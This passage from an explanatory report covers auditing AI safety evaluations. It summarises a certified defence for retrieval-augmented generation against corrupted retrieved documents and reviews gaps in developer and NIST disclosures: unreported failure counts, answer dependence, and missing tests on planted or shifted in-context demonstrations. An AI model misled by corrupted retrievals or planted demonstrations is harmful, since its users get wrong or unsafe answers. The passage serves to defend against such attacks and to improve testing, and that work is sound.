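*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) groups retrieved documents. Larger groups provide more information for each answer but leave fewer groups to vote. If the corrupted groups outnumber the clean ones, certification is impossible. For answers longer than a number, the method counts keywords across the separate answers and gives the model only the common keywords to write its final answer.

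### What developers and public bodies disclose

Outsiders can rarely do these calculations from developers' documents. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures reported the dependence between answers.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, gives a figure that seems exact but is incomplete. Of 328 prompts, 4 produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful.

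Kaur's review covers the reporting of failures but not whether developers test models on shifted or planted demonstrations, and no public survey of system cards appears to have checked this. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes long adversarial conversations, which are not a substitute for many-shot tests.

Official guidance currently focuses on other kinds of evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted practices for automated benchmark evaluations and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as a way to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations. Elsewhere, NIST says it is an open question which methods can distinguish best- or worst-case performance from average reliability.

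*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a separate NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends mixed models, which can estimate several sources of variation at once. The report illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. An auditor could use a mixed model to separate variation between context draws from variation between queries.

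A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes adversarial testing, evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results. NIST's new testing programme keeps its test data hidden from models and will start with vision-language models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For an audit of in-context learning, the hidden data would have to include demonstrations as well as queries.

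Shifted or planted demonstrations are not the stated subject of any of these initiatives. To fill this gap for leg counting, a developer would publish the population of demonstrations, the number of draws and queries, the exact failure counts, and the assumed or measured ρ. The developer would also report which edits the search tried, how often the search succeeded against a model with a known weakness, and how the judge's labels compared with those of blinded human raters.
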